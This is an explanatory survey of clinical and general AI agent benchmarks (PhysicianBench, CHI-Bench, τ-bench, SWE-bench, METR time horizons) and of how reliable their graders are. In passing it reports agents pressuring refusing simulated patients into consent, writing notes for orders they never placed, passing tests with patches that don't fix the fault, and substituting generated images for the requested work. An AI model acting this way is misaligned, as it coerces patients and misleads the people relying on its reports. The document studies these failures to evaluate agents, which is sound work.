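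Google's rise from 6% to 59% is far too large to be luck. Newer models are probably better at searching a record, placing orders and finishing tasks. Better medical knowledge is unlikely to be the main cause, since the older model already answered medical questions well. The tasks have been public since May, so developers may also have trained on them or on similar ones. OpenAI's score hardly changed, even though GPT-6 Astra did better than Google's and Anthropic's models on HealthBench Professional.

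Requiring models to pass every checkpoint in a task lowers their scores considerably. In November, the ten leading models failed 912 of 6,700 checkpoints (13.6%) but about half of the tasks. With an average of 6.7 checkpoints per task, they would have completed about 38% of tasks (0.864^6.7) if failures were independent. They completed 49.7%, which suggests that failures tend to cluster in the same tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 failed about 62 checkpoints across 38 tasks, so it missed only one or two in most of those tasks. How much a near miss matters depends on the checkpoint, since a missing referral could harm the patient but a missing line in a note might not.

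### Where the agents fail

Clinical reasoning accounted for about half of all failed checkpoints in May, so Liu and colleagues call it the main bottleneck. But about half of the checkpoints test reasoning, so it would account for roughly that share of failures even if every stage were equally hard. The failure rates that *InclusionMed* reports for each stage are a better measure of how hard each stage is.

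| Stage | Share of checkpoints | Share of failures, May | Median failure rate, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding data | 15% | 12% | 4.9% |
| Clinical reasoning | 53% | 50% | 12.8% |
| Placing orders | 17% | 19% | 17.4% |
| Writing the note | 15% | 18% | 14.6% |

By this measure, agents are weakest at placing orders. The most common failure is what Liu and colleagues call an output gap, in which the agent mentions the right order in its note but doesn't place it. In a hospital, this could be hard to notice, because a colleague who read the note might assume the order had been placed. Among the ten models in November, Grok 4.7 failed 26.8% of the ordering checkpoints, and Claude Fable 5.1 failed 10.7%.

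Errors in reasoning are usually omissions. In a close comparison of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, Liu and colleagues found few wrong conclusions like the one in the adrenal case. More often, the agent was broadly right but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a warning. Claude Opus 4.6 also contradicted the record at times, for example by saying a patient was not taking a type of stomach-acid drug when the chart listed one. On the tasks where GPT-5.5 did better, it made more tool calls and covered more of the required items. PhysicianBench, like HealthBench, therefore partly measures thoroughness.

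The instruction often lists what to look for, so the low failure rate for finding data doesn't mean that agents can read a long chart well. *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) tested chart reading more directly, with 1,268 invented patients whose records span several visits. Models had to reconstruct each patient's list of diagnoses. Their scores combined the share of diagnoses they found with the share of their answers that were right, giving more weight to severe conditions. The best model scored 0.73, level with the average of seven physicians on a matched subset but well below the best physician's 0.89. The best models also missed about half of the relevant findings when they summarized a chart.

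### Insurance and care management in CHI-Bench

*χ-Bench* (also written CHI-Bench; Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on administrative work in the US healthcare system. It has 75 tasks, 25 in each of three workflows.

*Prior authorization* is the permission that an insurer requires before it will pay for certain treatments. The agent works for the clinic requesting it. In one task, a man with newly diagnosed lung cancer needs a PET/CT scan, for which his insurer requires four kinds of document. The pathology report is on file but not attached to the request, and nobody has written a statement of how the scan would affect his treatment. The agent has to attach the report, ask for the statement and resubmit the request.

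In *utilization management*, the insurer's side of the process, staff decide whether a treatment is medically necessary and covered. In one task, a man who snores and stops breathing in his sleep needs an overnight sleep study. The agent checks his chart against nine criteria in the insurer's policy. During a case, it can switch from acting as a nurse who reviews the request to acting as the medical director who decides on it.

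*Care management* supports high-risk patients between appointments. The agent reads the patient's chart, talks with the patient, asks for consent, carries out an assessment and writes a care plan. A model plays the patient. Fifteen of the 25 patients refuse to take part at first, and whether they change their minds depends on how the agent behaves toward them.

For all three workflows, the agent uses 87 tools to operate 20 simulated applications. It also has a handbook of 1,290 documents on procedures, medical policy and the software. The instruction gives the agent its role, the case and some rules, but the agent has to find the procedure in the handbook. Once it hands a case to the next role, it can't correct the earlier step.

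A run earns a reward of 1 only if it passes two checks. First, code checks the simulator's records, including the final status of the case, the required documents and letters, and whether the agent changed anything outside its case. A model judge then assesses the agent's reasoning, such as whether it applied the right policy and supported its decision with evidence from the chart. A run with a plausible medical argument still fails if the agent doesn't cite the policy section that the case requires.

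In the original results from May 2026, the best agent completed 28.0% of the tasks. Each model below ran in its developer's agent software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

| Model | All tasks (%) | Prior authorization | Utilization management | Care management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.0 | 18.7 | 41.3 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.2 | 24.0 | 34.7 | 20.0 |
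| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24.4 | 24.0 | 17.3 | 32.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.9 | 29.3 | 32.0 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.1 | 14.7 | 6.7 | 0.0 |

The overall score hides large differences between the workflows. GPT-5.5 did best on prior authorization but almost never completed a care management task.

Chen and colleagues classified 5,886 failed runs across 30 combinations of model and agent software. Errors of medical or procedural judgement caused 35.4% of the failures. In another 23.3%, the agent never took a required final action, as with the missing orders in PhysicianBench. Agents got stuck, ran out of time or refused to act in 15.6%, and misread or broke a policy in 13.2%. In 337 runs, the agent kept reframing or expanding the offer until a patient who had refused said yes. Chen and colleagues warn that completing a workflow isn't enough to show safety, because an agent can move a case forward by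 pressuring the patient in this way.

The best score hadn't improved by November, despite six months of new models. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon tied for first in *InclusionMed*, completing 25.3% of tasks, while GPT-6 Astra completed 16.0%. The settings had changed since May, with OpenAI's models now running in Codex, Google's in Gemini CLI, and all the others in Claude Code. But the new settings don't appear to have been harder, because Grok 4.3, an older model tested both times, scored 5.8% in November and between 0.4% and 5.8% in May, depending on the agent software. The drop in the best score from 28.0% to 25.3% is only about two tasks and could be chance.

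### Many cases and two agents

Administrative staff usually work through a queue of cases. To imitate this, Chen and colleagues gave an agent all 25 cases from one workflow in a single session. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 together averaged about 23% when they handled cases separately, but 3.8% in the long sessions.

The agents could take the cases in any order and finish one before opening the next, but they worked on many at once. In the runs that the researchers inspected, a median of 21 cases were open at the same time. The agents saved partial work on most of them but brought few to a decision. In prior authorization, neither agent submitted any requests. Their 8% score on those tasks presumably came from cases in which the right outcome was to hold the request back.

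Limited memory doesn't fully explain the drop. GPT-5.5 filled its context window, the amount of text it can work with at once, and had to condense its history several times in each prior authorization session. Claude Opus 4.7 never filled its window, but it finished about as few cases. A hospital could avoid much of the problem by starting a new session for each case, so the 3.8% is mainly a reason not to give one agent a long queue in a single session.

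Chen and colleagues also had two copies of GPT-5.5 handle prior authorization together, one for the clinic and one for the insurer. GPT-5.5 completed 30.4% of the 23 tasks in this experiment when it worked alone on the clinic's side. The pair completed none, and in 18 tasks the insurer's agent never finished the medical director's decision. The paired test was stricter, since a run passed only if both sides met every requirement, but it also shows that these agents were far from handling a request from start to finish without staff.

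### Images and databases in HealthAgentBench

An agent can also help clinicians and researchers by analysing data, rather than placing orders or closing cases. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research project separate from PhysicianBench, tests this with 75 tasks in nine categories. The agent works in a terminal, where it can run commands, write programs and use image-processing software. It has no general internet access, and the correct answers are kept outside its environment.

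| Area | Categories |
|---|---|
| Scans | Correct a faulty chest X-ray report; identify abnormalities on CT; answer questions about MRI |
| Pathology | Choose slides that contain tumour; choose tumour areas within a slide |
| Patient records | Find errors in a database; answer questions that need several searches; predict medical events |
| Prognosis | Predict cancer survival |

In the X-ray task, the agent gets a patient's past chest X-rays and a report whose findings contain errors. It can zoom in on the images and compare them with earlier ones before writing a corrected report. In the database task, the researchers insert errors into real hospital records, such as physiologically impossible values, and the agent has to find them. To predict medical events, the agent explores a patient database, chooses a statistical method, trains a predictive model and applies it to new cases.

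Each task has a pass-or-fail rule suited to the work. A corrected X-ray report must have no clinically significant errors, while some other tasks require the result to reach a set level of performance. An agent could guess correctly on a single yes-or-no question half the time, so the researchers combine several questions into one task and require every answer to be right. This makes lucky passes rare, but it also lowers the scores of fairly accurate agents. An agent with a 90% chance of getting each of ten independent answers right would pass about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

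In the paper's October 2026 revision, Claude Opus 5.5 completed the most tasks, 43 of 75 (57.3%). GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each completed 38, and the weakest of the six agents completed 24. Each agent had one attempt per task, so the five-task lead could be due to chance. The agents did comparatively well at choosing tumour areas and predicting events from records. They had more trouble with CT and MRI scans and with finding every error in a database. Most categories have only 5 to 15 tasks, so their scores are imprecise.

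### What earns a pass

The four benchmarks all test clinical agents, but a pass means something different in each.

| Benchmark | Work tested | What the agent must get right | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | One lookup or order, in most tasks | The answer or the text of the order | 69.67% in the original 2025 results |
| PhysicianBench | A specialist consultation | Data, reasoning, orders in the record and a note | 46.3% in May 2026; 62% in November |
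| CHI-Bench | Insurance and care management | The final state of the case and policy-based reasoning | 28.0% in May 2026; 25.3% in November |
| HealthAgentBench | Analysis of images and records | A result that meets the task's standard | 57.3% in October 2026 |

PhysicianBench and CHI-Bench provide the best evidence that an agent can act, because their graders inspect the records it leaves behind. HealthAgentBench provides good evidence of analytical skill but little evidence about whether an agent would place the right order afterwards.

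Tests of clinical agents can check for the right actions without checking for harmful ones. Liu and colleagues describe PhysicianBench's code graders as checking for the orders a task expects, so an unnecessary extra prescription might go unpenalized unless a model judge's rubric covers it. CHI-Bench fails a run if the agent changes another patient's record, but that check wouldn't catch a harmful decision about the right patient.

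A correct result can also come from a poor investigation. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 cases from real hospital records. In each case, the agent investigates a clinical question and answers yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate". In one case, a patient with liver disease became confused, and the agent had to decide whether the record established what triggered the confusion. Infection of the fluid in the patient's abdomen was a dangerous possible cause, but nobody had tested the fluid. The right answer was that data were missing, but 13 of the 16 systems answered yes or no.

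The best system answered 76.1% of all cases correctly. Scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points when Chatrath and colleagues credited only correct answers reached without shortcuts that their clinical board had prohibited. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 72.7% to 57.9%, losing credit for about a fifth of its correct answers. Benchmarks that grade only the final result would have credited all of those answers.

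### Why progress has been uneven

From May to November 2026, the best score on PhysicianBench rose by about 16 points, while the best on CHI-Bench stayed roughly level. Task length doesn't explain the difference, since PhysicianBench tasks take about 27 tool calls on average and people completed the CHI-Bench tasks in an average of 21 steps.

A more likely reason is where the necessary knowledge comes from. PhysicianBench relies heavily on general medicine, which models learn from their training data, and its instructions spell out the main steps. In CHI-Bench, the agent has to find and follow a particular organization's rules. When Chen and colleagues removed the workflow part of the handbook, GPT-5.5's score on utilization management fell from 32.0% to 17.3%. But more guidance didn't always help. In prior authorization, GPT-5.5 did slightly better with neither the workflow handbook nor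 the medical library than with only one of them. When it had only one, it kept checking and didn't submit requests when it was uncertain.

CHI-Bench also requires agents to deal with other people and make decisions they can't reverse. In PhysicianBench, an agent can search until it reaches its step limit, and no patient or colleague responds to it. Better searching and more complete notes would raise its PhysicianBench score, but they wouldn't help it persuade a reluctant patient without pressuring them.

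Training may contribute too. Liu, Zhang and colleagues chose a terminal for HealthAgentBench partly because developers optimize their coding agents for terminals. An agent could therefore do well on some of the benchmark's tasks by applying programming skills to medical data. There is no comparable reason to expect progress in coding to improve conversations with patients or decisions about insurance. But HealthAgentBench's published results all come from one set of recent models, so they can't show how quickly agents have improved on it.

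Part of the difference may come from the benchmarks. Some CHI-Bench tasks may have debatable answers or unusually strict checks, which would limit how high any agent could score. Chen and colleagues haven't yet measured how well skilled staff would do on the full set, so it isn't clear how far above 28% agents could get.

Rankings differ even among these agent benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra tied for second on HealthAgentBench but was well behind the leaders on PhysicianBench and CHI-Bench. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, ranked fourteenth of 22 in *InclusionMed* on work for healthcare professionals, but came fourth on CHI-Bench with 24.0%, close to the leaders and ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. A hospital that wanted help with insurance requests could overlook GLM-5.3 if it looked only at clinical scores.

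## What do agent benchmarks outside medicine measure?

Most agent benchmarks test programming, customer service, office software or freelance work. Developers report scores on them when they release a new model, and clinical benchmarks use many of the same methods. What a score means depends on the grader's standard for success, which ranges from code that passes a few tests to work a client would pay for.

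### Hidden software tests

SWE-bench takes its tasks from the history of open-source software projects. Suppose a user reported that a calendar program crashes on 29 February, and a programmer later fixed it. The agent receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to repair the fault. The grader then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. Some of these tests, such as one that opens the calendar on 29 February 2024, failed before the programmer's fix and must now pass. Others passed before the fix and must still pass, to check that the agent's repair hasn't broken anything else they cover.

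SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems that people checked for unfair tests, was long the usual benchmark for coding agents. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how the company stopped using it because of design flaws and contamination, and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a successor with longer tasks. Frontier models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation because it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were defective.

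Developers now report results on newer tests. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, lists scores of 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 and 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, the highest among the five models compared.

Terminal-Bench also checks results with tests, but its tasks cover anything a person might do at a command line, such as configuring a server. On Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a version for scientific research, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1%.

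### Would a project accept the code?

Open-source projects are run by maintainers, programmers who review each proposed change (a patch) before merging it into the official version. They may reject a patch even if it passes the tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review agents' patches as they would in real life.

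The patches came from five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches, of which 265 had passed the hidden tests and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they were not told which patches came from AI.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so a rejection doesn't always mean the code is bad. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into a score of 50%. After this correction, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower on average than on the automated tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

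Some of the rejected patches were just untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the reported problem. In the calendar example, an agent could pass the test by making the program skip 29 February 2024, and the program would crash again in 2028. The tests rarely rejected valid code. Among the patches that failed them, the maintainers found valid code for only one of 27 problems.

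The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on what agents can do, and newer models may have narrowed it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a later experiment in which agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The project's maintainer estimated that about 70% of their ideas could in principle go into the project, but this is one person's estimate and it covers ideas rather than finished code.

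Clinical benchmarks need the same kind of study. PhysicianBench's code can confirm that a referral is in the record, but the specialist who receives it might still send it back.

### A customer service task in τ-bench

In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an agent handles customer service for an online shop or an airline. It has tools that read and change the company's database, and a written policy to follow. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that describe what the customer wants. The agent can learn this only through conversation.

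In one of the 115 shop tasks, the customer is Mei Davis, who is in debt, sad and "very brief". She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers the one that saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. A successful run could go as follows:

1. Davis asks for the return and the exchange together.
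2. The agent finds her account and reads the order, which lists the water bottle at $54.04.
3. It looks up cheaper pet beds and chairs, and calculates that the exchange would save $41.64.
4. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The agent explains this and gives her both amounts.
5. Davis chooses the return. The agent asks her to confirm, then calls the return tool with the order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card.
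6. Davis has no more questions, and the customer model ends the conversation.

The grader compares the final database with the correct one, in which the bottle's return is the only change. It also searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64". Each check gives 0 or 1, and the reward is their product, so the agent must pass both. This method needs tasks with exactly one correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo, examined those with low success rates, and reworded ambiguous instructions.

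An agent can still pass after breaking the rules. If it returned the bottle without asking Davis to confirm, it would violate the policy but earn full marks, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. The software prevents some violations, for example by rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply other rules itself. The airline's booking tool accepts any number of paid bags, so the agent has to work out the free allowance from the passenger's cabin and membership level.

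In the original results, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 in the shop was about 25%. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in this paper because a company needs an agent that treats the same request correctly every time. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, they estimate pass^k for that task as

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. This is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With six successes in eight runs, pass^3 is 20/56, or about 36%. Cubing the observed success rate of 75% would give 42%, and on average that shortcut makes agents look more consistent than they are.

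Later versions of τ-bench have more demanding simulated customers. In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the customer can use tools too, as *MUA-RL* (2025) explains, so the agent may have to talk the customer through a repair instead of making it directly. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) gives the customers emotions. Its tasks are also longer, with correct solutions averaging 6.5 tool calls, compared with 3.0 in τ-bench.

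### Operating a desktop

τ-bench agents call tools that programmers made for them, but many office programs offer only a screen. OSWorld tests whether an agent can operate a computer through its desktop. The agent looks at screenshots, moves the mouse and types, and a script then inspects the result, such as the contents of a saved spreadsheet. A hospital might need this skill for older software that has no FHIR interface.

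Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, compared with 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. These scores include partial credit, so they aren't comparable with pass@1 scores. An agent could average 89.3% by finishing most tasks and failing the rest completely, or by leaving a small part of every task undone. An agent that left every task slightly unfinished would be much less useful for work that nobody checks.

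### Paid freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests agents on projects that clients had already paid professionals to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The agent gets the client's brief and files. Human judges then compare its work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

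Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* uses a bathroom redesign project to explain why people still judge the models' work. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic images. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive image, but made it with an image generator instead of its own 3D model, which was crude and had no surface textures. A judge can detect the substitution only by opening the 3D file in the right program. An automated judge that the Center tried passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges passed 6.3%.

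| Best score at the time | Remote Labor Index (%) |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5 |
| Claude Fable 5, mid-2026 | 15.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3 |

Part of the early rise may come from the harness. For the 2026 runs, the Center gave agents up to 24 hours per project and access to more than 30 professional programs. It also added a second agent that criticized the work as a demanding client would. The latest jump looks more like an improvement in the model, since Anthropic reports a score of only 17.9% for the previous version, Claude Fable 5.1.

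The 41.3% score is stronger evidence of usable work than the same score on a coding test would be, because people compared complete deliverables with work a client had paid for. But Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on almost six projects in ten.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The agent itself usually takes much less time than a person would.

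METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. The 228 tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. Each agent attempts every task six times. METR then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds the human time at which that chance is 50%.

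GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its success rate varied between tasks of about that length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest.

Claude Opus 4.5 reached a time horizon of about 4.9 hours in November 2025, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

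These estimates have become very uncertain. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks, so few tasks were left that could show the limit of its ability. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

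### From 50% to 99%

A long 50% horizon says little about how reliably a model does short tasks. METR's curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so the chance of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The longest task that the model completes with probability p is therefore

t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β).

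Suppose two hypothetical models both have a 50% horizon of 16 hours. Model A has an 80% horizon of 4 hours, the figure Naam gives for Claude Mythos Preview in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Model B has an 80% horizon of 2 hours. β is therefore 1 for A and 2/3 for B.

| Required success rate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours | 2 hours |
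| 90% | 1 hour 47 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 1 minute |

Models A and B have the same 50% horizon, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of ten. On a five-minute task, which is perhaps how long the potassium order takes, A would fail about once in 200 attempts and B about six times.

These 99% figures assume that the curve holds far from where METR measured it. If 2% of runs failed for reasons unrelated to task length, such as a misread instruction, the model would have no 99% horizon. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

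The shape of the curve is also in doubt. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and results from 26 models. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that take 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For the same reason, human time is a poor guide to an agent's reliability on short tasks, which include many clinical orders.

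Agents have shorter time horizons in everyday work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined tasks that the company's researchers had delegated to agents. Without help, the agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours and 35% of tasks that would take 4 to 8 hours. Naam estimates from company data that the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes in OpenAI's work and 9 minutes in Google's, compared with 4 hours on METR's tasks.

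The two kinds of horizon aren't directly comparable. METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert who knows the project could be up to ten times faster, so the same work can count as hours on METR's scale and minutes on a company's. Real requests can also be vague or impossible, although Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for this. Still, a manager who relied on the benchmark horizon would expect far too much of an agent.

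In some fields, task length hardly predicts whether an agent will succeed. On the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer, so the Center for AI Safety doesn't calculate a time horizon for it. Current models struggle to transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

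### What carries over to clinical work

Mei Davis's return and the potassium order both require the agent to search a database with tools, apply a written rule and make exactly one correct change. In longer software tasks, as in CHI-Bench's insurance cases, the agent must recover from failed steps and finish the job. An agent that often breaks a shop's returns policy is therefore a poor choice for applying an insurer's policy.

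But a model that is better at programming isn't necessarily better at clinical work. The first three rows below come from Anthropic, and the last two from the InclusionMed project's runs.

| Benchmark | Claude Fable 5.1 (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 32.4 | 42.8 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 56.3 | 65.5 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 52.6 | 68.1 |
| PhysicianBench | 62 | 46 |
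| CHI-Bench | 25.3 | 16.0 |

GPT-6 Astra leads by 9 to 16 points on the programming and terminal tests and trails by about as much on the clinical ones. A hospital that chose between these two models by their coding scores would probably pick the one less suited to clinical work, though the harnesses differed and two models are too few to support a general rule.

General benchmarks don't test whether an agent knows medicine, notices that a vital test result is missing, or can talk to a frightened patient. Most are also poor measures of how much harm an agent's mistakes would do. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work, which includes the fact that very few of the tasks punish errors. An agent can often try something, see it fail and try again. A software maintainer can reject a bad patch before anyone uses it, but a patient may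 take the wrong drug before anyone notices the mistake.

τ-bench gives an agent 0 if it fails to return the water bottle, and also 0 if it cancels another customer's order. A clinical benchmark with the same rule would score a missed potassium order and a tenfold overdose alike.

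## How are runs scored, and how far can the scores be trusted?

A benchmark score summarizes hundreds or thousands of verdicts. Each verdict comes from a program, a model judge or both, and these graders make different kinds of mistakes. Even with perfect graders, the score would vary with the choice of tasks and from one run to the next.

### Programs, model judges and hybrids

A program check always gives the same verdict on the same output, but the verdict can still be wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes a check that looks for the word "Paris" in answers to a question about the capital of France. That check would pass the reply "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time.

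Checks of the final record avoid this problem because they inspect what the agent did, not how it worded its answer. But they can miss an unnecessary order or an unsafe procedure. Undeserved passes may be common. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Cao, Driouich and Thomas in which 27% to 78% of agents' reported successes reached the right final state but broke the required procedure.

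A model judge can assess reasoning and free text. For each checkpoint that a judge grades in PhysicianBench, Liu and colleagues list the required clinical points with their correct values, how to verify them, and the criteria for pass, partial and fail. The judge can still misread a note or accept a confident statement that the record contradicts. Its accuracy also depends on what the designers show it. If it sees only the agent's closing message, it can't tell whether the agent placed a referral or just said it had.

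*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) therefore shows its judges every tool call and result. In this Amazon benchmark, agents help simulated patients with tasks such as booking appointments and renewing prescriptions. The judges also see the patient's full story, which the agent must ask for, so they can assess whether the agent asked enough before acting.

Hybrid graders combine code with a model judge. In PhysicianBench's hybrid checkpoints, the judge picks out a number from the agent's note and code does the calculation. This prevents arithmetic mistakes by the judge, but it could still pick the wrong number if the note contains several.

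CHI-Bench requires a run to pass both the program and the judge. This lets fewer bad runs through than either check alone would, but it also fails more good ones. For example, if the program failed 5% of good runs and the judge independently failed 10%, only 85.5% of good runs would pass both (0.95 × 0.90).

### Partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring

Designers also have to decide how to score a run that is partly right. PhysicianBench gives no credit for a task unless every checkpoint passes. *InclusionMed* reports failure rates that let readers calculate what the same runs would have scored with partial credit.

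| Model | Checkpoints passed (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91 | 62 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87 | 46 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 80 | 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 80 | 33 |

Partial credit makes the agents look much closer to finishing the work than they are. It also hides the difference between the two Kimi models, which each failed 132 of the 670 checkpoints. Kimi K3's failures were spread over 67 tasks and Kimi K3.1 Pro's over 59, so a physician would have to correct fewer of Kimi K3.1 Pro's cases.

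All-or-nothing scoring magnifies graders' mistakes. PhysicianBench averages 6.7 checkpoints per task, so if graders wrongly failed 2% of the checkpoints that an agent had met, about 13% of flawless runs would fail (1 − 0.98^6.7).

Averages can also hide a dangerous failure. PatientAgentBench scores each conversation from 1 to 5 on six qualities and combines them with weights, of which clinical safety has 2.0 out of 8.3. An agent that doesn't give a crisis line to a suicidal patient must get 1 for safety. If it got 5 for everything else, its overall score would be

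(2.0 × 1 + 6.3 × 5) / 8.3 = 4.04.

Vatanparvar and colleagues warn that the overall score is not a safety gate and that users should inspect the safety score separately.

### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers usually test a model judge by comparing its verdicts with those of physicians. The simplest measure is the percentage of verdicts on which they agree, but this can be misleading when most criteria receive the same verdict.

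| | Judge: met | Judge: not met |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician: met** | 88 | 5 |
| **Physician: not met** | 5 | 2 |

They agree on 90 of the 100. But each of them passes 93 criteria, so they would often agree even if they graded at random at that rate. Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds this chance level:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Both graders would pass a criterion by chance 0.93 × 0.93 of the time and fail it 0.07 × 0.07 of the time, so pₑ is about 0.870. Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.870) / (1 − 0.870), or about 0.23.

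The low kappa reflects a real weakness in the judge, which caught only two of the seven failures the physician found. If the two graders had both passed 45 criteria, both failed 45 and disagreed on the other ten, five in each direction, they would still have agreed on 90%, but kappa would have been 0.80.

Because kappa depends heavily on the mix of verdicts, some researchers prefer other measures. HealthBench uses macro F1, which averages an F1 score for passes and an F1 score for failures, so rare failures count as much as common passes. Each F1 score combines the share of the physician's verdicts of that kind that the judge matched with the share of the judge's that the physician matched. Like kappa, Gwet's AC1 corrects for chance agreement, but it assumes much less of it when one verdict dominates. These measures give very different results for the 100 verdicts in the table.

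| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.23 |
| Macro F1 | 0.62 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 |

A judge with an AC1 of 0.89 may therefore be no better than one with a kappa of 0.23.

### Do model judges agree with physicians?

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found ten studies that reported kappa between a model judge and human experts. The values ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78. The studies covered different healthcare tasks, so the median doesn't show that any particular judge is reliable.

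The evidence is weaker for HealthBench itself. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.709 for the original GPT-4.1 judge, which is about how well physicians agree with each other. That isn't high, since random guessing would score about 0.5 if physicians marked half the criteria as met.

Disagreement among physicians limits how well anyone can validate a model judge. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians graded the same 911 items and agreed on 75.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.51. The model judge reached about 0.70 against the benchmark's reference labels in each of three runs. The higher figure doesn't show that the judge is better than the physicians, because agreeing with a settled set of labels is easier than agreeing with one other person. On 52 cases that overlapped with HealthBench, English-language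 judges reached a macro F1 of about 0.67 against physicians, compared with 0.73 between physicians.

Some of the disagreements are substantive. *ClinConsensus* reports that many disagreements involved broadly plausible replies that left an emergency threshold, a limit on medication or a follow-up plan implicit. One grader may give credit for what a reply implies, while another may require it to be stated.

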